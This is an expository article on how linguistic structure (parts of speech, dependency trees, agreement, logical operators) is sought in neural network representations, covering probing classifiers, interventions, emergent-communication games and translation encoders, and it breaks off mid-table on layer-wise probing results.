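# Linguistic structure inside neural networks: how learned representations are compared with grammar, and what the comparison shows

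## Grammar, vectors and what counts as a match

Linguists describe a sentence as a structure in which words belong to classes, group into phrases and depend on one another. A neural network that translates the same sentence, or predicts its next word, represents it as lists of numbers. Research on linguistic structure in neural networks compares these two descriptions. The numbers often correspond to the linguist's structure, even though nobody builds that structure into the network. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in a single family of networks and concluded that these networks encode a fair amount of syntactic knowledge, but that much less is known about how they process it.

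### What syntax describes

Syntax is the part of grammar that concerns how words combine into sentences. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models encode using constructed sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*. The words in this sentence fall into classes called parts of speech. *Mouse* and *cat* are nouns, *moves* is a verb, *by* is a preposition and *the* is a determiner. Some neighbouring words also act together as a unit, called a constituent. *By the cat* is a constituent, and so is *the mouse by the cat*, since *it* can replace all five words. *Cat moves* is not a constituent, although the two words are adjacent.

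A dependency tree describes a sentence through links between single words. Every word except one, the root, depends on another word, called its head, and each link is labeled with the kind of relation.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | mouse | determiner |
| mouse | noun | moves | subject |
| by | preposition | cat | case marker |
| the | determiner | cat | determiner |
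| cat | noun | mouse | modifier |
| moves | verb | none | root |

The table follows Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating text in many languages. Other schemes draw some links differently and may, for example, make *by* the head of *cat*. Researchers who compare a network with a sentence's tree are therefore always comparing it with the tree that one scheme assigns.

Linear distance, counted in words along the sentence, differs here from distance in the tree, counted in links. The verb *moves* stands four words after *mouse* and one word after *cat*. In the tree, a single link joins *mouse* to *moves*, while the path from *cat* to *moves* has two links and runs through *mouse*. Although *cat* is next to the verb, it is not the subject, because it belongs to a phrase that tells us which mouse is meant.

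The labels matter as much as the links. In both *The cat chases the mouse* and *The mouse chases the cat*, one link joins each noun to *chases*. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses this pair to show that tree distances alone don't determine who is chasing whom, because the two trees differ only in which noun is labelled "subject" and which is labelled "object".

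Agreement makes the tree structure of a sentence visible in the form of a word. An English verb in the present tense matches its subject in number, so *The mouse by the cats moves* is correct and *The mouse by the cats move* is an error. Two sentences like these, which differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other not, form a minimal pair. The plural *cats* is an attractor, a noun close to the verb that is not its subject and that can mislead a reader or a model. Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that in the overwhelming majority of English sentences, the noun nearest before the verb is the head of the subject. A network that matched each verb to the last noun before it would therefore score well on average without identifying their subjects, which is why the rare sentences with attractors are valuable to researchers.

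### From words to vectors

A neural network is a large arithmetic function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Many units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights start at random values. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, over many examples sets all the weights.

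The function takes only numbers, so each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Training sets these numbers too, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Linzen and Baroni give the toy example of (1, 2.5, 3) for *table*, (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for *desk* and (2.1, −3, 4) for *dog*. The straight-line distance from *table* to *desk* is about 0.3, and from *table* to *dog* about 5.7. Much of the research on network grammar measures such distances and directions in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

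An embedding covers a single word. A recurrent network handles a sentence by reading it one word at a time and keeping a running vector, the hidden state. In the simplest version the hidden state after word *t* is

*hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)*

where *xₜ* is the embedding of the new word, *hₜ₋₁* is the hidden state before it, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and *σ* is the fixed curve. Whatever the network retains about *mouse* by the time it reaches *moves* has to survive several rounds of this update. Later recurrent networks, above all the long short-term memory network (LSTM), add gates that control how much of the old state each new word overwrites.

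For translation, engineers join two such networks. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder produces the translation from them, one word at a time. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM encoder and decoder on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. Their encoder compressed a sentence of any length into 8,000 numbers, and the decoder used only these numbers and the French words it had already produced. Training adjusted the weights to maximise the probability of the correct translation, which is the product of each word's probability given the encoded sentence and the words before it. The single fixed-size vector is a bottleneck, which *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) removed with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw on all of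 the encoder's hidden states.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then dropped recurrence altogether. Their transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps one vector for every word position (strictly, for every token, which may be a word or a piece of one) and revises all of them layer by layer. Within a layer, each position produces three vectors from its current one: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions open to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

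*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* collect the queries, keys and values of all positions, *dₖ* is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the query at *moves* fits the key at *mouse*, the new vector for *moves* takes in much of the value from *mouse* in one step, however many words stand between them. Each layer runs several of these attention computations, called attention heads, in parallel. A second part of the layer then transforms each position's vector separately. Attention by itself does not take word order into account, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding sine and cosine values that depend on its position. Their encoder and decoder had six layers each, with vectors of 512 numbers.

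The vector at a given position and layer is called a representation or a hidden state. At the bottom of a transformer, the vector for *mouse* depends only on the word and its position. In higher layers it also depends on the context, so researchers look there for traces of sentence structure. The available context varies with the design. A translation encoder uses the whole sentence at every position, while a decoder takes context only from earlier positions, so its vector for *mouse* cannot depend on the later word *moves*.

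The two training tasks that matter most in what follows are translation and language modelling. A language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that follows. In Linzen and Baroni's example, the model should give *play* as high a probability as possible after *the children went outside to*. A variant called masked language modelling, used to train the widely studied model BERT, hides words inside a sentence and trains the network to restore them from the words on both sides. Translation requires pairs of sentences and language modelling only raw text, and neither task provides the network with parts of speech, constituents or trees.

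Both tasks do reward grammatical information indirectly. After *The mouse by the cats*, a network can give *moves* a higher probability than *move* if it has registered the number of the subject, but not if it has registered only the last noun. The reward is small, however, because few sentences contain attractors like *cats*, and it depends on predicting the right word, not on how the network stores the structure.

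### Symbols and continuous numbers

Grammatical trees and vectors seem to be different kinds of description. A tree is discrete, so *mouse* either is the subject or isn't, while vectors are continuous, so a small change in any number gives another valid vector. It is also not obvious how a vector could represent the arrangement of words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with the simplest way of combining words, adding their vectors. Addition ignores order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* receive the same sum. To distinguish them, the network needs some way to tie *cats* to the subject position and *dogs* to the object position in the first sentence, and the reverse in the second. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

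The dispute over whether neural networks can represent constituent structure is much older than current language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. Their best-known argument starts from the observation that anyone who understands *John loves the girl* can also understand *the girl loves John*. This is what one would expect if sentences have constituents, because both sentences combine the same parts in the same pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase). If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, understanding one would not help with the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that mental representations must have parts too, and held that the networks of their day had no such representations. They did allow that a network might serve as the hardware on which a symbolic system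 runs.

At about the same time, Smolensky showed in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that vectors can hold constituent structure after all. His method, the tensor product representation, multiplies a vector for each element with a vector for its position and adds the products. This left open whether a network would learn anything similar through training.

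In *Finding Structure in Time*, Jeffrey Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, generated from a vocabulary of 29. Each word's input code was arbitrary and gave no information about its class. After training, Elman averaged the 150-number hidden vectors that each word had produced in all its contexts and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that need an object from verbs that exclude one. Elman reports a warning from a colleague, Tony Plate, that the averaging may itself produce part of this pattern, because words of one class follow similar words and the hidden vector depends heavily on what came before.

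In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) moved from word classes to the harder case of sentence structure, with Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection in mind. A small grammar with relative clauses generated the new sentences. In one of them, *boy who boys chase chases boy*, the main verb has to agree with a noun on the far side of another clause. The network failed to learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple ones. Elman then compared the hidden vectors for the *boy* sentence with those for its plural counterpart, *boys who boys chase chase boy*. Along one direction, the vectors differed throughout the relative clause and converged once the main verb had appeared, when the subject's number no longer mattered. The encoding degraded after about three levels of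 embedding.

These were toy languages. The first attempts to look inside networks that handled real text were equally informal. Sutskever and colleagues plotted their translation network's hidden states for a handful of phrases and saw that the states were sensitive to word order and fairly insensitive to whether a phrase was active or passive. Such plots are suggestive, but they are compatible with quite different conclusions about what the network has learned.

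### Three strengths of match

In the weakest sense, a network's vectors match a grammatical analysis if the structure it describes can be recovered from the vectors alone. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the network's frozen representations. This is a low bar, because a trained linguist can work out the structure from the words alone, so any vectors from which the words can be reconstructed also contain that information. Recovering the structure is more interesting when the method used to recover it is simple.

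A stronger claim is that the vectors have the same form as the grammatical structure, meaning that relations among the vectors mirror relations in the analysis. For instance, words that are close in the tree might be close in the vector space, or every subject might lie in the same direction from its verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a scheme that contains the grammatical information but lacks this form. A network might have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and an unrelated feature for "John as the one who is loved". Anyone with the list of features could tell who loves whom, but the features would not reflect that the same noun occupies two different positions in the grammatical analysis.

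The strongest claim is that the network relies on this arrangement to produce its output. If it does, an intervention (a deliberate change to the vectors) should have the effect that the analysis predicts. For example, changing the subject from singular to plural inside the network should change *moves* to *move*. This evidence is harder to get, and Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies use interventions. Even a network that depends heavily on whether the subject is singular or plural might store that information in a form unlike any linguist's tree.

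Linzen and Baroni stress that recovering information from a representation does not establish that the network uses it. An invented network makes the gap plain. It reads the words before a verb, ends with a hidden state of two numbers, *s* and *n*, and has to choose between *moves* and *move*. The number *s* is +1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural, and *n* records the same for the noun nearest the verb. The output layer computes

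*0 × s + 1 × n*

and chooses *moves* if the result is positive and *move* if it is negative. After *The mouse by the cat* the hidden state is (+1, +1), and the network correctly chooses *moves*. After *The mouse by the cats* it is (+1, −1), and the network wrongly chooses *move*. A probe that reads *s* reports the number of the subject correctly both times. Yet if an experimenter changes *s* by hand, the output stays as it was, whereas a change to *n* reverses it. Training could well leave a network in this condition. If none of the training sentences contained an attractor, *s* and *n* were equal in all of them, and an output layer that ignores *s* fits the data exactly as well as one that ignores *n*.

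Real networks also carry information their task does not require. In Elman's 1991 study, the network did not need to track how many clauses had gone before in a sentence such as *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, but its hidden states still differed from one relative clause to the next. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained a similar network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden states encoded the entire path through the grammar. Elman, citing later work by the same three researchers, noted that such a network distinguished between paths even when the task did not depend on the distinction. A probe for the path would have succeeded there without showing anything about how the network made its predictions.

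## Matching vectors to phrases by meaning in a communication game

A network trained on text may pick up grammatical structure by imitating what people write. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, looked for such structure in a network that learned to play a communication game without any language input. They then used phrases that people had written for the same game to interpret the network's vectors.

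### The game and the network

A speaker and a listener both see a world of 1 to 20 objects with attributes such as colour and shape. Only the speaker knows which objects form the target set, and has to send a message that lets the listener identify it. Human speakers write phrases like *everything but the blue shapes*. The 4,170 phrases, for 273 instances of the game, come from the GENX data of FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation*. Each phrase comes with a logical form, a formula that is true of exactly the objects the phrase describes.

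In the network's version, the speaker is a recurrent encoder that takes the objects and their target labels as input. Its final hidden state, a vector of 64 numbers, is the message. The listener is a decoder without recurrence that classifies each object separately as inside or outside the target set, using the message and that object's attributes. Andreas and Klein trained the two together on randomly generated worlds until nearly all classifications were correct.

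The network was trained without phrases or formulas. But the target sets had the same form as those in GENX, and Andreas and Klein note that negation, conjunction ("and") and disjunction ("or") all occur in the training data, as in *all the pieces that are not tan arches*. The network therefore had to communicate the kinds of sets that people describe with *not*, *and* and *or*.

### When a vector and a phrase mean the same

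Andreas and Klein compared message vectors of 64 numbers with English phrases using an idea from formal semantics, which treats the meaning of an expression as its truth conditions. A phrase's logical form selects a set of objects in any world. A message vector does too, because an experimenter can hold the vector fixed, give the decoder the objects of a different world, and record which ones it accepts. A vector and a phrase are equivalent if they select the same objects in every world.

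The world in which the speaker produced the message is not enough to determine which phrase matches it. Suppose that world contains a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle, and the two red objects are the target. *Red*, *not blue* and *not a triangle* all select the target, and so does the message of any network that plays correctly. The three phrases differ in a second world that contains a red triangle and a green triangle. There, *red* selects only the red triangle, *not blue* selects both objects, and *not a triangle* selects neither.

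Andreas and Klein therefore sampled many other worlds *Wᵢ* from the data and built a table of decisions for each logical form *e* and each message vector *f*:

*rep(e) = {⟦e⟧ at Wᵢ}* and *rep(f) = {⟦f⟧ at Wᵢ}*

where ⟦ ⟧ stands for the objects selected. Phrases with the same logical content always receive the same table, whatever their wording. In the slides for their talk, Andreas and Klein use *not the red squares* and *not red or not square* as an example. Two different meanings could still agree on every sampled world by chance, so the test is approximate. It develops an approach from *Translating Neuralese* (2017), which paired messages with phrases that induce similar beliefs about the state of the world.

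For each test world, Andreas and Klein compared the network's message with the logical form that people had most often expressed for the same target. The two agreed on 92% of individual objects, on all the objects of a world in 63% of worlds, and on the full table in 35% of cases. A world counts as a match only if every object in it agrees, and a table only if every world does. Random guessing gives 50% of objects and practically no complete worlds. Another baseline, the literal theory, treats the message as a list of the target objects, so it accepts an object only if it exactly matches a member of the original target set. It reached 74%, 27% and 5%. When applied to new worlds, the messages therefore behave much more like human descriptions than like lists, although the match is imperfect in about two thirds of cases.

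This kind of agreement depends only on what the messages mean, so a network could place each meaning at an arbitrary point in the 64-dimensional space and score just as well.

### Negation as a matrix

If the space has a regular arrangement, the step from *red* to *not red* should resemble the step from *square* to *not square*. Andreas and Klein collected pairs of messages *f* and *f′* from the training data such that *f* was equivalent to some logical form and *f′* to its negation. They then looked for a single matrix *N* that turns each *f* into its partner, choosing the one with the smallest total squared error:

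*N = argmin Σ ‖Nf − f′‖²*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *N(Σ f fᵀ) = Σ f′fᵀ*, and therefore

*N = (Σ f′fᵀ)(Σ f fᵀ)⁻¹*

if the inverse exists. The restriction to a matrix is what gives the test its force, since an unrestricted function could simply memorise the partner of every vector.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this works. The objects differ only in colour, and the decoder knows a red object as (2, 0), a green one as (−1, 2) and a blue one as (−1, −2). It multiplies the message by the object's vector entry by entry, adds the products, and accepts the object if the sum is positive. The message (2, 0) scores 4 for red and −2 for each of the others, so it means *red*. The message (−2, 0) reverses these scores and means *not red*. In the same way, (−1, 2) means *green* and (1, −2) means *not green*. Only one matrix fits both pairs:

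*N = [−1 0; 0 −1]*

*N* changes the sign of every entry. It turns the message for *blue*, (−1, −2), which was not used to fit *N*, into (1, 2). The new message scores 2 for red, 3 for green and −5 for blue, so it means *not blue*.

With this simple decoder, changing the sign of a message reverses every decision. The real decoder is nonlinear and its *N* has 4,096 entries, so a similar result was not guaranteed. Andreas and Klein applied *N* to test messages whose meaning they knew and passed the transformed vectors to the decoder. The decoder's decisions matched the logical negation on 97% of objects, 81% of worlds and 45% of full tables, compared with 50%, 12% and 3% for the literal theory. In a two-dimensional plot of the messages, *N* roughly mirrored them through a central point, much as in the example.

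This is better evidence than a successful probe would be, because the network's own decoder uses the altered vector and its decisions change as predicted. But it is evidence only about the decoder. The encoder never receives the message for *red* with an instruction to negate it, so it may compute the vectors for *red* and *not red* by separate processes whose results happen to be opposite.

### Why "and" and "or" fit less well

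For the two binary operations, Andreas and Klein collected triples in which the third message was equivalent to the conjunction, or to the disjunction, of the first two. Since *red and square* means the same as *square and red*, they applied one matrix *M* to both messages and added the results:

*M = argmin Σ ‖Mf + Mf′ − f″‖²*

The solution has the same form as before, with *f + f′* in place of *f* and *f″* in place of *f′*. They estimated one *M* for conjunction and another for disjunction.

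| Operation, after Andreas and Klein | Objects | Worlds | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: operator | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Negation: literal theory | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| Disjunction: operator | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| Disjunction: literal theory | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| Conjunction: operator | 90% | 56% | 37% |
| Conjunction: literal theory | 81% | 19% | 1% |

For conjunction, the 90% is only nine points above the literal theory, which already gets 81% of objects right. The lead is much clearer for whole worlds and tables. Disjunction has the larger lead on objects but the lowest score on full tables. Andreas and Klein concluded that both operations have counterparts in the message space, but that a linear map does not capture them everywhere.

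The two maps could not both have been exact if each meaning has exactly one vector. *Red and red* means *red*, so if *a* is the vector for *red* and *M* is the matrix for conjunction, then *Ma + Ma = a* and *Ma = ½a*. The same holds for every other message, so *M* is half the identity matrix on the space that the messages span. *Red or red* also means *red*, so the matrix for disjunction must be half the identity on that space too. Both operations would then give the midpoint between the two messages' vectors, and *red and square* would have the same vector as *red or square*.

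Representing *or* by a midpoint fails when *or* is nested, even if no other operation is involved. *A or (A or B)* means the same as *A or B*, but taking midpoints gives *¾a + ¼b* for the first and *½a + ½b* for the second, and these are equal only if *a* and *b* are the same vector. The only comparable requirement for negation is that *not not red* means *red*, and a mirror image satisfies it because reflecting a vector twice returns the original.

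The whole argument depends on the assumption that each meaning has one vector, but a trained network can have several vectors for the same meaning. In the colour example, every positive multiple of (2, 0) means *red*, because only the signs of the scores count. Addition then works as disjunction in some cases. The sum of *red* and *green* is (1, 2), which selects both red objects and green objects, and *red* plus *red* is (4, 0), which still means *red*. In other cases addition works as conjunction, since *not red* plus *not green* is (−1, −2), the message for *blue*. But it fails as conjunction for *red and green*, which should select nothing. A linear operator can therefore score well on the combinations in a data set without matching the logical operation on all combinations.

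Researchers can design representations that avoid the collision. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each concept as a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) instead of a point. Conjunction is the intersection of two subspaces, disjunction is the space they jointly span, and negation is the space at right angles to the original. Intersecting a subspace with itself or adding it to itself leaves it unchanged, but the two operations are still distinct. By contrast, according to *NSFL* (2026), a paper on logical search queries, standard retrieval models tend to give different operators a single representation that resembles a union.

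Andreas and Klein put "syntax" in quotation marks when they describe their result, and they use the word in a narrow sense. They found operators on meanings, so one can predict what a transformed message selects from what the original selects. The messages have no word order, and the experiment did not compare vectors with parse trees. Truth conditions could not have supported that comparison, because they treat *not the red squares* and *not red or not square* as the same despite their different structures. Andreas and Klein also applied each operator only once and left nested operations for future work. Other methods have recovered nested structure from vectors.

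### Measuring composition in learned codes

The operators test one consequence of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. In *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, Andreas (2019) proposed a general measure, the tree reconstruction error. The experimenter supplies the known structure of each input, such as *((red circle) (blue triangle))*, and chooses a rule ∗ for combining vectors. An optimiser then finds a vector for each basic element so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the network's actual representations:

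*f̂(dᵢ) = ηᵢ* for a basic element, and *f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) ∗ f̂(d′)* for a combination

The error is the average distance that remains, and it is zero exactly when the representations are fully compositional under the chosen rule. Andreas proves that if every input has its own structure and any rule is allowed, some rule always brings the error to zero by listing the right answer for each combination. The choice of rule must therefore be restricted, and the linear maps of 2017 were one such restriction.

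Andreas then trained 100 speaker–listener pairs to communicate about two objects with two attributes each, withholding a third of the possible object pairs. The rule for combining vectors was *Aθ + Bθ′*, with a different matrix for each part, because plain addition doesn't preserve which element belongs where. Pairs with more compositional codes showed a smaller drop in performance from familiar to new objects (*r* = 0.50). They also earned lower rewards overall (*r* = 0.57), largely because some failed speakers sent the same message every time, which is trivially compositional. Two pairs whose codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

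Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, examined the link with generalisation on a larger scale. Their speaker described an input with two to four attributes in a short string of symbols, and the listener had to reconstruct it. One of their three measures, positional disentanglement, is high when each position in the string gives information about a single attribute:

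*posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)*

*L* is the length of the message, *I* measures how much the symbol *sⱼ* reveals about an attribute, and *H* measures how much the symbol varies. The symbol reveals most about attribute *a₁* and second most about *a₂*. A second measure applies the same idea to symbol counts, ignoring order. The third, topographic similarity, measures whether similar inputs receive similar messages.

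With a large enough variety of inputs, the agents handled unseen combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy was unrelated to how compositional their code was. The correlation was significant for at least one measure of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings, and codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 on the positional measure. In one successful code, the third symbol identified the first attribute 89% of the time, the second symbol identified the second attribute 68% of the time, and the first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguity. New listeners did learn compositional codes faster. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue that this advantage depends on the task. They constructed non-compositional codes by hand that networks learned as fast as compositional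 ones, or faster.

The measures may be partly at fault. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, describes Conklin and Smith's re-analysis of the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues used. Topographic similarity understates how compositional a code is when the code has several forms for one meaning. Once Conklin and Smith allowed for this variation, they found that compositional structure emerged reliably and helped generalisation. Topographic similarity is based on much the same assumption as the argument about *and* and *or*, that each meaning has one form.

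The game also affects which structures can appear. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), agents each saw part of a sequence of frames and sent their own message about it. Four agents developed a code with nearly perfect positional structure in all 80 training runs, while two agents did so in 54% of runs. A single sender did so in 35%, even though it had as many possible messages as the four agents had together.

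Attribute games of this kind give agents little reason to develop anything like *not*. Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Paying Attention to Function Words*, reports a proof that when the task is to identify one object from a fixed set, the listener can treat every complex signal as a conjunction in which each symbol narrows the choice. The 2017 game differed because its targets were sets, some of them best described by what they exclude. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, also had agents communicate about sets of objects and obtained more systematic codes than with single objects. To look for logical operations in these codes, they trained a model to rebuild the codes from their parts.

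### Logical operators in language models

Large language models do learn from text, and negation in them also has a regular geometry. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took 150 sentence pairs such as *We will not finish the chapter tonight* and its positive counterpart, and averaged the differences between their hidden states at one layer. They then added a multiple of this average difference *d* to the hidden states of new source sentences while the model translated them:

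*h′ = h + αd*

A positive α should insert a negation into the translation and a negative α should remove one. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of six models, adding negation worked for 95% to 99% of sentences and removing it worked for 93% to 98%, across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The weakest result was 60%, for adding negation to French sentences in Qwen3-4B. Random directions typically had no effect. A direction computed from English alone also worked in the other languages, though less evenly.

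Reflecting a vector twice with *N* returns it to its starting point, whereas adding *d* twice moves it further in the same direction, so the experimenter has to know whether the sentence is already negated. The direction *d* marks a sentence as negative or positive, but does not by itself determine what the negated phrase refers to.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues make this point in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) with the prompt *An animal that is not an amphibian is a*. The word *not* doesn't favour any particular animal, so adding its effect to that of *amphibian* cannot produce *mammal*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that early attention layers carry information about *not* to the position of the negated word, and middle layers then produce a vector for the whole phrase. For *not gas*, for example, the output of the middle layers raises the probability of *solid*. They found that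 alternatives were promoted in this way in over 80% of their examples, and that the negated concept was suppressed in over 30%. But the six models they tested preferred the correct answer to negated prompts only 45% to 58% of the time, because later attention layers favoured words associated with the negated concept. Disabling those layers raised Llama's score from 50.5% to 67.8%.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give suppression a larger role. They asked models questions such as *What is not the capital of Spain?* and found that the models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had answered correctly without *not*. In Gemma 3-12B, negation shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean shift (1 means identical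 directions). Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The network weakened its retrieval of *Madrid* and promoted a default alternative such as *Paris*, largely regardless of which answer it had to exclude. The two studies' results may differ because *gas* has natural opposites and *Madrid* doesn't. In both studies the model needs only one acceptable word, while the decoder in the 2017 game had to identify every object outside the original set.

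Most of the evidence on *and* and *or* in language models comes from probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to separate true from false simple statements and tested them on compound ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes carried over to both conjunctions and disjunctions, but did better on conjunctions in three topics. Whether they carried over to negated statements depended on the model. They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These results show that the truth of a compound statement can be read from the hidden state, but they don't identify an operator that computes it from the truth of the parts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that such probes become much less reliable when a statement takes even a few steps to evaluate.

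## Reading grammar out of translation encoders

Researchers were already using probes in 2016, when the leading machine translation systems were recurrent networks. Translation data have no grammatical labels, so if a probe can recover such labels from the encoder's vectors, this suggests that the network picked up the information while learning to translate. Transformers have since replaced these networks, so the scores in the older studies are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the same procedure and many of the same controls.

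### The probing classifier

The experimenter trains a translation network and then freezes it, so that its weights no longer change. The encoder reads sentences that already carry linguistic labels, and the experimenter stores the vector *x* that it produces at each word. A small classifier then learns to predict the word's label from this vector. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used a classifier with one hidden layer:

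*y = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *y* contains a probability for each label. Training adjusts only *W₁* and *W₂*. The experimenter then measures how often the most probable label is correct on new sentences.

The classifier receives one vector at a time, without the neighbouring words, so any information about context has to come from the encoder. The classifier is small because a large one might learn much of the grammar itself. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) also tried a purely linear classifier in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* and found similar trends, with lower scores overall.

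An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, though some vary, such as *moves*, which is a verb in *the mouse moves* and a noun in *chess moves*. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* that giving each word its most frequent tag is right 92% of the time on a standard English test set. A vector that identified only the current word could hardly support a better score, so a probe that clearly beats this baseline must be using context. A much weaker baseline gives every word the most common tag in the whole data set.

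### Voice, tense and whole trees

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, first tested whether a translation encoder's vectors show if a sentence is active or passive. They recorded the vector that an English–French encoder produced for each of 10,000 English sentences and trained a simple classifier on 9,000 of them. It identified the voice of the other 1,000 correctly 92.8% of the time. Always answering "active" would score 82.8%, and the classifier did no better (82.7%) when the vectors came from a network that had learned only to copy English sentences.

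Shi, Padhi and Knight then added two more sentence-level labels, tense and the sequence of constituents at the top of the tree (such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase). For individual words, they predicted the part of speech and the smallest constituent containing the word. They used a network that copied scrambled English sentences, which have no syntax to learn, as a lower bound, and a network trained to output parse trees as an upper bound. The encoders for translation into French and German scored between these bounds and did better than the network that copied unscrambled English. Word-level labels were easier to predict from the lower layer and sentence-level labels from the upper one.

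To recover whole trees, they kept each encoder frozen and trained a new decoder to write out the parse tree as a string of brackets and labels. The trees decoded from a translation encoder were much closer to the correct ones than those decoded from a copying encoder. They captured much of the sentences' overall structure but missed finer syntactic details that the network trained for parsing got right.

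The copier is a good control for the possibility that the decoder, a far more powerful probe than a small classifier, simply learned to parse. The copier's vectors preserve the words of the sentence very well but still gave poor trees. The part-of-speech results are less secure. Belinkov and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier studies, including this one, compared such results only with a baseline of the single most common tag. None of these experiments tested whether the translation decoder relied on the grammatical information. Testing that requires interventions, such as altering individual units of a translation network.

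### What different layers contain

In the 2017 study, Belinkov and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of TED talks in several languages. In two-layer encoders, the first layer gave better part-of-speech predictions than the second for every language pair compared. Adding the second layer still improved translation, raising BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 1.1 points for Arabic to Hebrew. The lower layer seemed to represent the form of words, and the upper layer more of their meaning.

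In some cases the input mattered more than the layer. In the Arabic–English network, part-of-speech accuracy for Arabic rose from 80% to 94% when the encoder built its word vectors from letters. Arabic marks definiteness with a prefix and often marks plurals with a suffix, and a network that treats each word as a single symbol cannot detect these in a word that was not in its training data.

The 2018 study used semantic tags to test the idea about meaning. *Herself* is a pronoun in both *Sarah bought herself a book* and *Sarah herself bought a book*, but it is reflexive in the first sentence and emphatic in the second. A Spanish translator has to distinguish the two uses because the first corresponds to *se* and the second to *misma*. Belinkov and colleagues trained four-layer encoders on two million sentences from United Nations documents. The probes reached about 88% on semantic tags, compared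 with 82% for the per-word table, and generally did best with the fourth layer. On parts of speech, they reached about 92%, which only matched the table.

Blevins and colleagues extended the method to constituents of different sizes. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech and the labels of the three constituents directly above it in the tree. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the parent constituent of *cat* is the noun phrase *the cat*, the grandparent is the prepositional phrase *by the cat*, and the great-grandparent is the noun phrase *the mouse by the cat*. The results for a four-layer English–German encoder were as follows:

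| Label | Per-word baseline | Word embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0% | 86.2% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Parent | 81.9% | 80.2% | 89.8% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Grandparent | 54.2% | 53.7% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
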